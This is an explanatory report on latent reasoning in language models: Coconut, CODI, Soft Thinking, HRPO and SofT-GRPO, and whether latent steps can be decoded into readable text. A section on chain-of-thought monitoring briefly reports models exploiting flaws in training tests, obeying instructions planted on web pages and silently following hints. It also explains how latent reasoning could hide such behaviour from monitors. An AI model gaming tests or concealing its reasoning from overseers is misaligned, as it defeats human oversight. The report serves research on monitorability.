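# Latent reasoning that can still be read as text

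## What latent reasoning saves and what it hides

In latent reasoning, a large language model keeps the intermediate steps toward an answer as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of writing them out in words. Most models that reason at length write their working before the answer, so a person can read it. This is slow because the model has to run once for every word or word fragment. Researchers have therefore trained models to carry the working forward as vectors, which takes far fewer runs but leaves nothing to read. Several newer designs try to recover the text by shaping the vectors so that they still translate into words. How much to trust such a translation depends on details of how language models generate text.

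### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter model on which much of this research runs, has 50,257 of them. To generate text, the model first looks up the token embedding of each token so far, the vector by which that token enters the model (768 numbers in GPT-2 small). A stack of layers then processes these vectors, and at every position each layer can draw on the positions before it. The last layer's output at the newest position is the hidden state, hₜ. The model multiplies hₜ by a matrix W that has one row per vocabulary token, which gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

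p(next token) = softmax(W hₜ)

The model then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw from the distribution, looks up that token's embedding, and repeats the procedure at the next position. Each run of the model over a new position is a forward pass, the basic unit for measuring how much compute generation takes.

An explicit chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out token by token before its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, give a typical example. The model is asked how long John, who writes 20 pages a day, will need to write three books of 400 pages each. It writes 3\*400=1200, then 1200/20=60, then the answer, 60.

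Writing down the 1200 lets the model use it in further computation. A model has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass can carry out only so many operations one after another. Once the 1200 is a token, it enters the next pass at the bottom layer, and that pass can build on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a standard transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading models, this is the only way information can get from later layers back to earlier ones. Each position can also use the internal states of earlier positions, which a reader doesn't see. The written text is therefore a working memory that the model needs for long problems, but not a full record of the computation.

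A token also carries much less information than the hidden state that produced it. A choice among 50,257 tokens carries at most about 16 bits, while the hidden state has 768 numbers. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.4, and the first is chosen, the embedding fed back in contains nothing about the second. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* that most tokens in a reasoning chain serve fluency and contribute little to the reasoning, yet the model uses nearly the same computation on each of them as on the few hard ones. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *The Latent Space*, that converting hidden states to text takes further computation, because every written token requires a full forward pass and a probability calculation over the whole vocabulary.

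### Feeding the hidden state back

Latent reasoning cuts out the choice of a token. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the step in a general form that covers the main methods. Let eₜ₊₁ be the vector that enters the model at the next position. Then:

written step: eₜ₊₁ = embedding of the token chosen from softmax(W hₜ)

latent step: eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

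Here g is either the identity, so the hidden state goes back in unchanged, or a small learned function. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. After a number of latent steps, a second marker switches it back, and it writes the answer as usual.

A latent step takes roughly as much computation as a written token, since the model still makes a full forward pass and skips only the projection to the vocabulary and the choice of a token. Latent reasoning saves computation by using fewer steps. On school mathematics problems, the CODI method, described below, takes six latent steps and two markers, while its written counterpart averages about 25 reasoning tokens. Besides hiding the text, latent reasoning makes majority voting harder. A model that writes its reasoning can sample several chains for the same question and take the most common answer, but a model that feeds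 back its own hidden state follows the same path every time unless someone adds randomness.

Latent reasoning is also harder to train. When a model learns to write its reasoning, the training data contain the correct next token at every position, but nobody knows the correct next vector for a latent step. Coconut and CODI, the two methods that most later work builds on, handle this in different ways, and neither gives the latent steps a target of their own.

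Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), from Hao and colleagues, uses the identity for g and starts from a model that can already write its reasoning. Training then proceeds in stages. At stage k, the first k written steps disappear from the training examples and k × c latent steps take their place, where c is a number the researchers set. They used c = 2 for mathematics. John's problem would run like this:

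| Stage | What stands between question and answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3\*400=1200, then 1200/20=60 |
| 1 | two latent steps, then 1200/20=60 |
| 2 | four latent steps |

At each stage the model learns to predict only the text that remains. The chain of latent steps is differentiable, so the error on that text propagates back through the vectors and adjusts them. The gradual schedule is important because models trained on the final format from the start did no better than models that answered without any reasoning. Training also takes n + 1 successive forward passes for an example with n latent steps, which offsets some of the computation that Coconut saves in use.

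Hao and colleagues note that the training objective rewards a latent step for helping to predict the later text, not for compressing the written step it replaced. This matters for anyone who hopes to read the vectors. In John's case, the two latent steps of stage 1 could hold 1200, or something else from which the model can still get to 60.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, do without stages. They train one model on two tasks at once. As teacher, it writes out the reasoning and the answer. As student, it takes six latent steps and then writes the answer. A third term in the training objective ties the two together:

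total loss = α · (teacher's loss on its text) + β · (student's loss on the answer) + γ · (matching loss)

The matching loss applies at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer. At that position the teacher has its written reasoning behind it and the student has only its latent steps. The loss is the average absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's internal vectors there, taken over all M layers:

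matching loss = (1/M) Σₗ |hₗ(teacher) − hₗ(student)|

The gradient of this term reaches only the student's side, so the student moves toward the teacher but not the reverse. Shen and colleagues chose the colon because its internal vectors reflect everything the model has read so far. They derive, approximately, that a written chain of thought adds a shift to these vectors, and the student learns to produce that shift without writing out the chain. When they removed the matching loss, accuracy fell most of the way back to that of a model with no reasoning.

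CODI removed the last written step from the teacher's training examples (1200/20=60, in John's case), because otherwise the teacher could simply copy the result from that step at the colon, and the student would learn to match the copy. It also used a small two-layer network for g instead of the identity, which helped slightly, probably by letting the model tell latent inputs from ordinary tokens. As for readability, the supervision in CODI is even less direct than in Coconut, because all of it arrives at or after the colon, and the error signal for the first latent step has to travel back through all the others.

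### Reading a vector with the logit lens

The simplest way to get words out of a latent step is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in 2020. It multiplies a hidden state by the same matrix W that the model uses to write tokens, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. At the last layer, this is the same calculation the model makes when it writes a token, so the method needs no extra training.

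Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, demonstrate this on a Coconut model built from GPT-2 small. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution would be 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The numbers that ranked in the top three at each position were as follows.

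| Latent vector | Numbers among the top three tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 10 |
| 1 | 30 (first), −20, 20 |
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 5, 8 |
| 4 | 40 (first) and two near misses |
| 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 70 (first) |

The model feeds back only vectors 0 to 5. It computes the last vector while processing vector 5, and by then 70 is already at the top of the list. A person who knows the solution can follow it down the table, which shows two operands, their product, two more operands, their product, and then the sum.

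Even in this clean example, the reader has to do much of the interpretation. The list has no multiplication or plus sign in the right places, so the reader supplies the operations. It also has tokens that mean nothing here, including an end-of-text marker and the word "whereas". The method only finds ideas that fit into a single token, which is awkward for arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to count a 5 as 0.5, and in another problem the model seemed to represent 30% as 30, which their automatic search failed to match to 30/100. The method also can't show anything a vector encodes in directions that don't line up with vocabulary items.

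### Why anyone wants the text

Written reasoning lets a user find the line where a calculation went wrong, and it also helps catch misbehaviour. Korbak and his co-authors describe a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags suspicious passages for blocking or review. Such monitors work surprisingly often, because models that exploit a flaw in their training tests, or obey instructions planted on a web page, have frequently written in their reasoning that they were doing so, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack".

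In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why models think out loud. Models may have a propensity to do so, which is convenient, but further training could erode it. On hard enough tasks, thinking out loud may also be a necessity, because long serial computation has to pass through the tokens. Latent reasoning removes that necessity by letting the hidden state return directly to the bottom layer, so a long calculation no longer has to be written out. Korbak and colleagues therefore list such architectures among the ways this visibility could be lost, and ask whether hybrid designs could keep some of it.

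Written reasoning can still be an unreliable account of the computation. In experiments that Ferreira and colleagues build on, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a user's stated belief about the answer. Models often follow the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility from coverage. Roughly, legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning that mattered. A trace that omits the hint may be legible but still lack coverage.

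Text recovered from latent steps is also weaker evidence because the model doesn't use it. In an explicit chain of thought, the written tokens are the model's actual inputs, so its next steps depend on them, whatever they mean to the model. The table for Carmen's puzzles is a separate translation, and deleting it would leave the model's answer at 70. This report calls any text obtained from latent steps, by whatever method, a readout. A readout can be trusted only as far as tests support it.

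### Four things "decodable" can mean

Papers on latent reasoning often call their vectors decodable or interpretable, but that claim can be almost meaningless or very strong. It helps to ask four separate questions about any readout.

The method can nearly always produce some text, so producing text tells us little. The logit lens always has ten top-scoring tokens, because W assigns every token a score for any vector, even random noise.

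If the text is specific to this problem, the numbers 30, 40 and 70 should turn up for Carmen and not for a question about yogurt. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by searching the same lists for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps, and found them far less often than the correct solutions. This specificity doesn't explain where the pattern comes from. Aswal and colleagues found similar decodable patterns in control models whose hidden states are never fed back in, so the patterns cannot by themselves show that latent feedback is responsible for the reasoning.

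A readout is sufficient if it can replace the latent steps with little loss of accuracy. For example, a model given the text "30, 40" in place of its vectors should still reach 70. This test is informative only on tasks where the latent steps affect the answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps, so even an empty readout would count as sufficient.

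A readout is causal if editing the content it names in the latent steps changes the answer in the predicted way. If the 30 in vector 1 is Carmen's crossword time, changing the vector to encode 50 should move the answer from 70 to 90. An answer that stays at 70 suggests that the model got its total some other way, for instance from the question itself, but a jump to 12 shows only that the edit broke something. Causality is the most demanding of the four criteria, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim to meet it. They describe the solutions they recovered as correlational evidence.

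A readout may name one number that the model does use but miss half of the calculation, which makes it causal but insufficient. A capable model can also finish the problem from a readout that doesn't match what its own latent steps did, so a sufficient readout isn't necessarily causal.

Plain Coconut and CODI leave all of this to luck, since nothing in their training asks for vectors that translate into words. Four families of design do ask for it, or keep some of the words:

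- The model feeds back a soft token, an average of token embeddings weighted by its next-token probabilities, so that each input is itself a weighted list of words.
- Training pulls the latent vectors toward the token manifold, the region of vector space where token embeddings lie and on which the model was pretrained.
- The model alternates latent passages with written text, so that part of the reasoning stays on the page.
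- Researchers train a decoder alongside the model to turn each latent step into the written step it stands for.

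## Feeding back a weighted mixture of token embeddings

A model that feeds back soft tokens takes in a weighted list of words at each reasoning step, so a person can in principle read everything that enters. In practice, most readers will look only at the top word of each list. Whether that is enough depends on how much information the other words carry and whether the model uses it. Experiments so far suggest that models without special training hardly use the other words.

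### One step of Soft Thinking

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, applied the idea to models that already reason at length in text, with no further training. Each reasoning step goes like this:

1. The model makes a forward pass and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. A filter keeps at most the 30 most probable tokens, and only as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability. From these the method keeps the top n and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. The best n was 15 for one model and 10 for the two others.
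3. The method averages the embeddings of the surviving tokens, weighted by the rescaled probabilities.
4. The average enters the model at the next position, where a written token would otherwise go.

With p[k] for the rescaled probability of token k and e(k) for its embedding, the vector is:

soft token = Σₖ p[k] · e(k)

Reasoning ends when the end-of-thinking marker becomes the most probable token, and the model then writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Zhang and colleagues add another stopping rule, which they call Cold Stop. Pretraining never showed the model a mixture, and a long chain of unfamiliar inputs can degenerate into repetition. Cold Stop tracks the entropy of the distribution:

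H(p) = −Σₖ p[k] · log p[k]

Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. If entropy stays below a threshold (0.01 to 0.2 in the tests) for a set number of steps in a row (128 to 1,024), the program inserts the marker and forces the model to answer. A model stuck in a loop predicts its next token with near certainty, so the rule should catch loops as well as reasoning that has finished.

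The averaging adds very little computation to a forward pass, so the method saves computation only if the reasoning gets shorter, as with other latent steps.

The weighting is essential. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues fed the raw hidden state back into QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, as Coconut does but without Coconut's training. The model solved none of the problems and ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens every time. With an unweighted average of the top five embeddings, it solved 6.66%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first failure to larger models usually having separate matrices for reading and writing tokens, so a hidden state doesn't resemble the inputs the model was trained on. A weighted average of embeddings at least stays between vectors that the model was trained to take as input.

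### Accuracy, length and the effect of Cold Stop

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on four sets of mathematics and science questions: MATH500, AIME 2024, GSM8K (school word problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The baseline was ordinary sampled text, with results averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The table gives averages over the four sets.

| Model | Sampled text: accuracy | Sampled text: tokens | Soft Thinking: accuracy | Soft Thinking: tokens |
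|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.84% | 6,472 | 86.32% | 5,719 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.32% | 4,995 | 83.03% | 3,875 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.31% | 4,486 | 82.42% | 3,683 |

The reasoning was 11.6% to 22.4% shorter. On three programming benchmarks, accuracy rose by less than one point and the reasoning was 16% to 19% shorter.

These gains are less reliable than they look. Zhang and colleagues report results for the best-performing combination of threshold and window, which favours their method. The largest gain, 6.45 points for QwQ-32B on AIME 2024, brings the score to 83.33%, or 25 of 30 problems. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, solved 24.

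The token counts cover only the problems that a method solved, so they can be misleading. On AIME 2024, the unweighted average used a mean of 6,556 tokens on its few correct answers, far fewer than Soft Thinking's 10,627, but a mean of 30,802 over all problems.

Much of the gain also seems to come from Cold Stop. Without it, Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B scored 73.33% on AIME 2024 and 56.98% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, while ordinary sampled text scored 76.88% and 62.00%. Soft Thinking beat sampled text only with Cold Stop. The text baseline had no stopping rule, so these comparisons can't show how much the mixture itself contributes.

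### A mixture of three tokens

Suppose the whole vocabulary consists of the numerals 4, 5 and 6, with these two-dimensional embeddings:

e(4) = (1, 0), e(5) = (2, 1), e(6) = (3, 2)

After some reasoning step the model gives 4 a probability of 0.5, 5 a probability of 0.2 and 6 a probability of 0.3. The soft token is

0.5 · (1, 0) + 0.2 · (2, 1) + 0.3 · (3, 2) = (1.8, 0.8)

Anyone who has the three weights and the embedding table can repeat this sum and get exactly the vector that entered the model, but they can't recover the weights from the vector and the table. Weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 also give (1.8, 0.8), because moving 0.2 of the weight from each outer numeral to the middle one doesn't change the average. The most probable token is 4 in the original mixture and 5 in this one.

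The ambiguity arises here because the three embeddings lie on a straight line. If e(5) were (2, 2) instead, the two coordinates and the rule that weights sum to 1 would determine all three weights. Real vocabularies are still ambiguous because they have many more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 small has 50,257 possible weights and only 768 coordinates to determine them. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that different distributions can produce the same vector whenever there are more tokens than dimensions.

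Truncation makes the weights much easier to recover. Someone who knows which ten tokens survived the filter can normally solve for their weights, because ten embeddings in a space of thousands of dimensions will rarely line up as they do above. It is still much easier to store the ten token numbers and their weights at each step than to search for them afterwards. The log must store the final weights, after truncation and rescaling. It then records everything the reasoning steps feed back, though the model can also draw on its internal states at earlier positions, as it can when it writes its reasoning in words.

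### What the top token could miss

A reader who sees only the top token of each mixture loses something, and simple counting gives a ceiling on how much. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the identity of one token carries log₂(150,000), or about 17 bits. A mixture of ten tokens can carry much more:

- There are about 2¹⁵⁰ ways to choose ten tokens out of 150,000, so their identity takes about 150 bits.
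- Nine weights stored at 8 bits each take 72 bits, and the tenth weight follows because they sum to 1.

The total is about 220 bits, roughly thirteen times what the top token carries. This is an upper bound for weights at that precision, because it assumes that every set of ten tokens and every set of weights is equally likely. In practice, a language model's top ten tokens are mostly close alternatives for the same position in a sentence, and one of them usually has most of the probability.

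*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) measured how far one token dominates by computing the entropy of the mixing weights along Soft Thinking chains. The entropy averaged 0.18 nats for QwQ-32B and 0.10 for the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B. A mixture of two tokens has an entropy of 0.18 nats when the split is about 96 to 4. The standard deviations, 0.34 and 0.26, are larger than the averages, so most mixtures are close to a single token and a minority are much more evenly spread. In the high-entropy cases the paper examined, the weight was split between prepositions or punctuation marks, not between the key entities of the problem.

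### Theory: following several paths at once

The promise of soft tokens rests on more than bits per step. If a vector can hold several candidate next steps, the model might pursue them all in parallel, an ability that this literature calls superposition. Zhang and colleagues support the idea with an approximation. The true probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning. For the first token t of the chain,

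p(y | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

They replace this sum with a single evaluation at the average token:

p(y | x) ≈ p(y | x, average of t)

Repeating the replacement at each step turns an exponential number of chains into one. The replacement is exact only if the model's output is a linear function of its input, and a deep network isn't linear. In the toy vocabulary, suppose the next step is to double the number, and the model is split evenly between 4 and 6. The true sum gives 8 and 12 a probability of one half each. But the average of e(4) and e(6) is (2, 1), which is e(5), so a model that receives it will answer 10.

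As Rizvi-Martel and colleagues summarise it, theoretical work by Zhu and colleagues from 2025 shows that a transformer can solve graph reachability more efficiently if it keeps several candidates in its latent state. Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether a chain of links leads from one point to another. The intuition is that a superposed vector could hold all the points reached so far, whereas a written step names only one. Such a proof establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that a model trained to predict text has them or that further training would find them.

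### Tests of whether models use the rest of the mixture

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used Zhang's code to run Soft Thinking on three 32-billion-parameter models and eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Its average accuracy was lower than that of sampled text on all three models. The right-hand column gives results for a randomised variant described below.

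| Model | Greedy text | Sampled text | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57% | 78.50% | 72.13% | 79.55% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64% | 82.35% | 80.06% | 83.04% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85% | 82.99% | 79.21% | 83.41% |

This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' results, and the most likely reason is that Wu and colleagues did not use Cold Stop. The procedure they describe ends only when the end-of-thinking marker is the most probable token. Their QwQ-32B score on LiveCodeBench, 57.71%, is close to the 56.98% that Zhang and colleagues got without Cold Stop, and well below the 62.72% they got with it.

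To find out why the mixture didn't help, Wu and colleagues collected nearly a million reasoning steps that QwQ-32B took on AIME problems. They ran the model three times at each step, with the full soft token, with only its top token, and with only its second token. They compared the predictions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The full mixture and the top token usually gave almost the same prediction. The second token's prediction was often as different from the mixture's as the measure allows.

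Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran a similar test with QwQ-32B on MATH500. Every 50 steps, they swapped the current soft token for its top token, left the earlier soft tokens in place, and compared the model's hidden states with and without the swap. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that the hidden states point in the same direction. They also used the logit lens at five layers to measure the entropy of the model's intermediate predictions. Entropy should be higher if a soft token keeps several options open than if the model is processing ordinary text, but the two entropy profiles were nearly identical.

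These swap tests share a weakness. If most mixtures are already 96% one token, replacing the mixture with that token changes almost nothing, so we learn little about how the model handles mixtures where a second token has substantial weight. A model that makes no use of the second token would get the same result as a model that rarely receives one with much weight.

Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. They picked steps where the top two tokens led to clearly different continuations, and set the weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4. They then applied the logit lens at each layer and counted how many of the mixture's top-scoring tokens also appeared in the list for each token alone. Overlap with both lists rose in the first two or three layers. In later layers, overlap with the first token's list rose to 100%, while overlap with the second token's list fell to only the tokens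 the two lists shared. So the second token influences the early layers, but its influence is lost later in the same forward pass, even when it has 40% of the weight.

The discarding produces a feedback loop: each step follows the top token, so the next distribution continues that token's path, and the chain drifts toward the model's greedy output. Wu and colleagues strung together the top tokens from Soft Thinking and compared them with the greedy text, scoring similarity by the longest sequence the two texts share. The top tokens matched the greedy text much more closely than sampled text did. The match weakened as the chains grew longer, so the small differences at each step add up.

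These findings are mostly encouraging for anyone who wants to read the reasoning. If the top token determines what the model does next, the text made of top tokens loses little at any one step and may be a nearly sufficient record of the reasoning. But the findings also weaken the case for using a mixture, since a model that ignores everything below the top token could just as well write that token down.

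### Whether training changes the picture

Wu and colleagues suspect that the transformer architecture and the practice of predicting one next token both make models reason along a single path at a time. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues have evidence that separates these two suspected causes. They studied Coconut, which feeds back hidden states rather than mixtures, on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues designed to reward following several paths at once. A typical puzzle gives rules such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories Rex belongs to.

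In four pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut's method, removing the latent steps at test time lowered accuracy by at most 1.0 percentage point, consistent with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result on logic puzzles. Under the logit lens, the final answer dominated from the first latent step onward. In a model that wrote its reasoning in text, the correct intermediate category was ahead in the early steps and the answer was ahead only at the end, as expected. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned to get the answer in a single pass and then copy it through the remaining latent steps.

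Small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, behaved very differently. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its latent steps and 13.8% without them, and a four-layer model scored 96.2% and 16.0%. Their latent vectors showed signs of superposition, with the correct next step and other possible steps present together. Transformers can therefore learn to use superposition, at least on a toy problem, and pretraining on text seems to get in the way. The entropy falls sharply in the last layers of the pretrained models, as they commit to one token, and much less in the models trained from scratch.

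Widening the vectors improved accuracy far more than adding layers, which fits the idea that the candidates have to share the limited space in one vector. It also means the theoretical benefits of latent reasoning have so far appeared in models nobody would deploy, and deployed models don't seem to make use of them.

### Adding noise to the mixture

Wu and colleagues try to break the feedback loop with random noise. Their better variant uses the Gumbel-Softmax trick. It draws a random number gₖ for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a long right tail, and computes new weights:

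yₖ = exp((log p[k] + gₖ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log p[j] + gⱼ) / τ)

Taking only the token with the largest log p[k] + gₖ would pick each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling does. The softmax also gives the other tokens some weight, and the temperature τ controls how much.

In the toy vocabulary, suppose the noise is 0.1 for the numeral 4, 0.3 for 5 and 1.2 for 6. At τ = 0.5, the value Wu and colleagues chose, the weights change from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to about (0.22, 0.05, 0.72), so 6 now has the largest weight, although 4 was more probable. At τ = 0.1, the same noise gives 6 a weight of 0.997, so the mixture is almost entirely the embedding of 6.

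With τ = 0.5, the noisy version had the best average on all three models in the table above. It beat sampled text by 0.4 to 1.1 points and plain Soft Thinking by 3 to 7 points, so randomness matters more than the mixture does. Because of the noise, the model's probabilities no longer determine the vector, so a reader needs the log to include the weights y after the noise.

### HRPO: a mixture added to a written token

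Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, keep an ordinary sampled token at every step and add the mixture to its embedding. They call the method HRPO (hybrid reasoning policy optimization). Let ê be the embedding of the sampled token, and m the weighted mixture, rescaled to keep its size in the usual range. The input to the next step is

next input = a · ê + √(1 − a²) · i · m

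The gates a and i are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, which multiply ê and m coordinate by coordinate. The model computes them from ê and a handful of learned parameters:

a = exp(−c · softplus(Λ) · r), with r = σ(Wₐ ê + bₐ) and i = σ(Wₓ ê + bₓ)

Here Λ is a learned vector, c is fixed at 8, softplus makes its input positive, and σ maps its input to between 0 and 1. At the start of training a is close to 1, so the sampled token dominates. Because of the square root, a gate of 0.95 still lets in up to 31% of the mixture.

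Yue and colleagues train the model with reinforcement learning. The model makes four or eight attempts at each question, each attempt scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts. This doesn't require written solutions, which Coconut and CODI both need. The sampled token makes the attempts differ, and it also seems to keep training stable. When they fed back only the hidden state, the output was nonsense and the reward stayed at zero. When they fed back only the mixture, the reward stayed close to HRPO's for a few hundred steps and then collapsed.

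They tested HRPO on the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and compared it with GRPO, the standard method for this kind of training with written tokens. On five science and mathematics benchmarks, HRPO averaged 61.7% against GRPO's 60.7% for the smaller model, and 70.0% against 69.1% for the larger one. On five sets of factual questions, HRPO beat the best competing training method by 3.0 and 1.3 points, respectively.

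The headline scores for factual questions use the best setting for each dataset. With one mixing temperature for all five datasets, the smaller model averages at most 32.4% instead of 33.7%, compared with 30.7% for the best competitor. HRPO also beat CODI on GSM8K, 72.0% to 65.8%, but the two serve different purposes, since CODI answers after six latent steps while HRPO generates a full chain of text.

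The tokens in an HRPO trace are part of the model's input, unlike a list of top tokens from Soft Thinking. The model samples each token and feeds it back with the mixture m added. The gates depend only on the sampled token and fixed parameters, so a log of that token and the distribution behind m is enough to rebuild the whole input vector. A reader who sees only the tokens misses whatever the mixture adds, and the mixture's share rose steadily during training.

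Yue and colleagues sort the traces that lead to correct answers into four groups: coherent English, English with odd tokens such as "%n" in place of a line break, passages that switch between English and Chinese, and text with stretches of nonsense. In an example of the last group, a question about (7⁻¹)⁻¹ leads into a remark about how to teach music, and then the mathematics resumes.

Even a fluent trace can contain errors that don't affect the answer. Asked whether the director of *The People vs. Larry Flynt* or of *Manila in the Claws of Light* died first, an HRPO model correctly chose the latter. But its trace gave the years of death as 1973 for Lino Brocka and 2012 for Miloš Forman, who died in 1991 and 2018. Small models make such mistakes in ordinary text too, so the mixture may not be the cause. The nonsense passages are more worrying, because a reader can't tell from the text whether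 the added mixture held the missing reasoning or the model didn't need those steps.

### SofT-GRPO: training on the mixture itself

SofT-GRPO, from Zheng and colleagues, trains a model to reason in soft tokens with no sampled tokens alongside them. Plain soft tokens are deterministic, but reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to compare. An earlier method added random noise directly to the soft token, which leads to the same ambiguity as in the toy example. If an attempt with the vector (1.8, 0.8) succeeds, it's unclear whether training should raise the probability of 4 or of 5, because both mixtures produce that vector.

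SofT-GRPO instead adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities, as Wu and colleagues do, and records the noisy values log p[k] + gₖ. During training it computes how likely these values are under the updated model. In the toy example, the numeral 6 had a probability of 0.3 and received noise of 1.2. If training raises its probability to 0.5, noise of only 0.69 would produce the same recorded value. Noise of 0.69 is more common than noise of 1.2 (the Gumbel densities are 0.30 and 0.22), so for that token the update makes the successful draw more likely. The other tokens enter the calculation in the same way. Each step therefore adjusts the probabilities of several tokens at once, whereas GRPO adjusts the one it sampled.

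Zheng and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics questions and tested them on five benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy for a single attempt, the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts, and the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Model and training | One attempt | Any of 32 attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | 61.28% | 82.39% | 5,298 |
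| The same model, SofT-GRPO | 61.39% | 85.18% | 6,517 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 32.60% | 55.32% | 5,254 |
| The same model, SofT-GRPO | 32.83% | 57.06% | 712 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 73.69% | 88.12% | 4,694 |
| The same model, SofT-GRPO | 73.74% | 90.18% | 4,870 |

SofT-GRPO and GRPO are practically tied on a single attempt, with an average difference of 0.13 points. When many attempts are allowed, SofT-GRPO does better by 2.19 points on average. It saved tokens on only one model, though by a large amount, and it lengthened the reasoning by 23% on the smallest. Training took two to three times as long as with GRPO. SofT-GRPO is an alternative to written reasoning with more varied attempts, but these figures give little reason to choose it for reducing computation.

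SofT-GRPO keeps at most five tokens per mixture and sets the Gumbel temperature to 0.1, so most mixtures are almost entirely one token, which makes them easier to read. By the formula above, even when a model gives two tokens a probability of one half each, the token with less weight gets more than a tenth of the total in only about 11% of draws, compared with half of draws at Wu's setting of 0.5. When Zheng and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.25 or allowed the least probable tokens into the mixtures, training collapsed, probably because the mixtures moved too far from anything the model had seen in pretraining.

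The top tokens of a SofT-GRPO chain read like the usual output of a reasoning model, starting with phrases such as "Okay, so I need to". But in one step of a GSM8K solution, the two leading tokens are "No" and "Yeah". Zheng and colleagues found no such blend in the untrained model's output on all 1,319 GSM8K problems, so they take it as a sign that training had taught the model to keep two branches open. A single example can't show that the model went on to use both, but it does show that the top-token text can mislead, since a reader would see only one of the two words. A log of five tokens and their weights at each step would show both.

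## Pulling latent vectors back toward the vocabulary

Soft tokens stay among the vectors that the model learned to process in pretraining, but the raw hidden states that Coconut feeds back can lie anywhere. Several newer methods still reason in latent vectors but build or train them to stay close to the vocabulary. Their designers mostly wanted better accuracy, and they got it. The little evidence available suggests that the vectors don't also become easier to read.

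### Why hidden states make poor inputs

Pretraining only requires a hidden state to give the right token a high score when the model multiplies that state by W. Vectors of very different lengths and directions can do this, so a hidden state doesn't have to resemble a token embedding.

A hidden state can strongly predict a token and still lie far from that token's input embedding. In the earlier example, the three numerals have embeddings e(4) = (1, 0), e(5) = (2, 1) and e(6) = (3, 2). If the model uses the same matrix for reading and writing tokens, the hidden state (5, 5) gives scores of 5, 15 and 25, so the model predicts 6 with near certainty. But this vector lies 3.6 units from e(6), while neighbouring numerals are only 1.4 units apart. The hidden state (10, −5) also predicts 6, with a probability above 0.99, and lies 9.9 units from e(6).

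Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, plotted this gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They projected the latent vectors and the whole vocabulary into three dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Before any forward pass, the latent positions hold ordinary embeddings and overlap the vocabulary, but after Coconut's reasoning steps the latent vectors lie far from it. The gap appears both in a model fine-tuned with Coconut on logic puzzles and in one with no fine-tuning, so Coconut's training doesn't close it.

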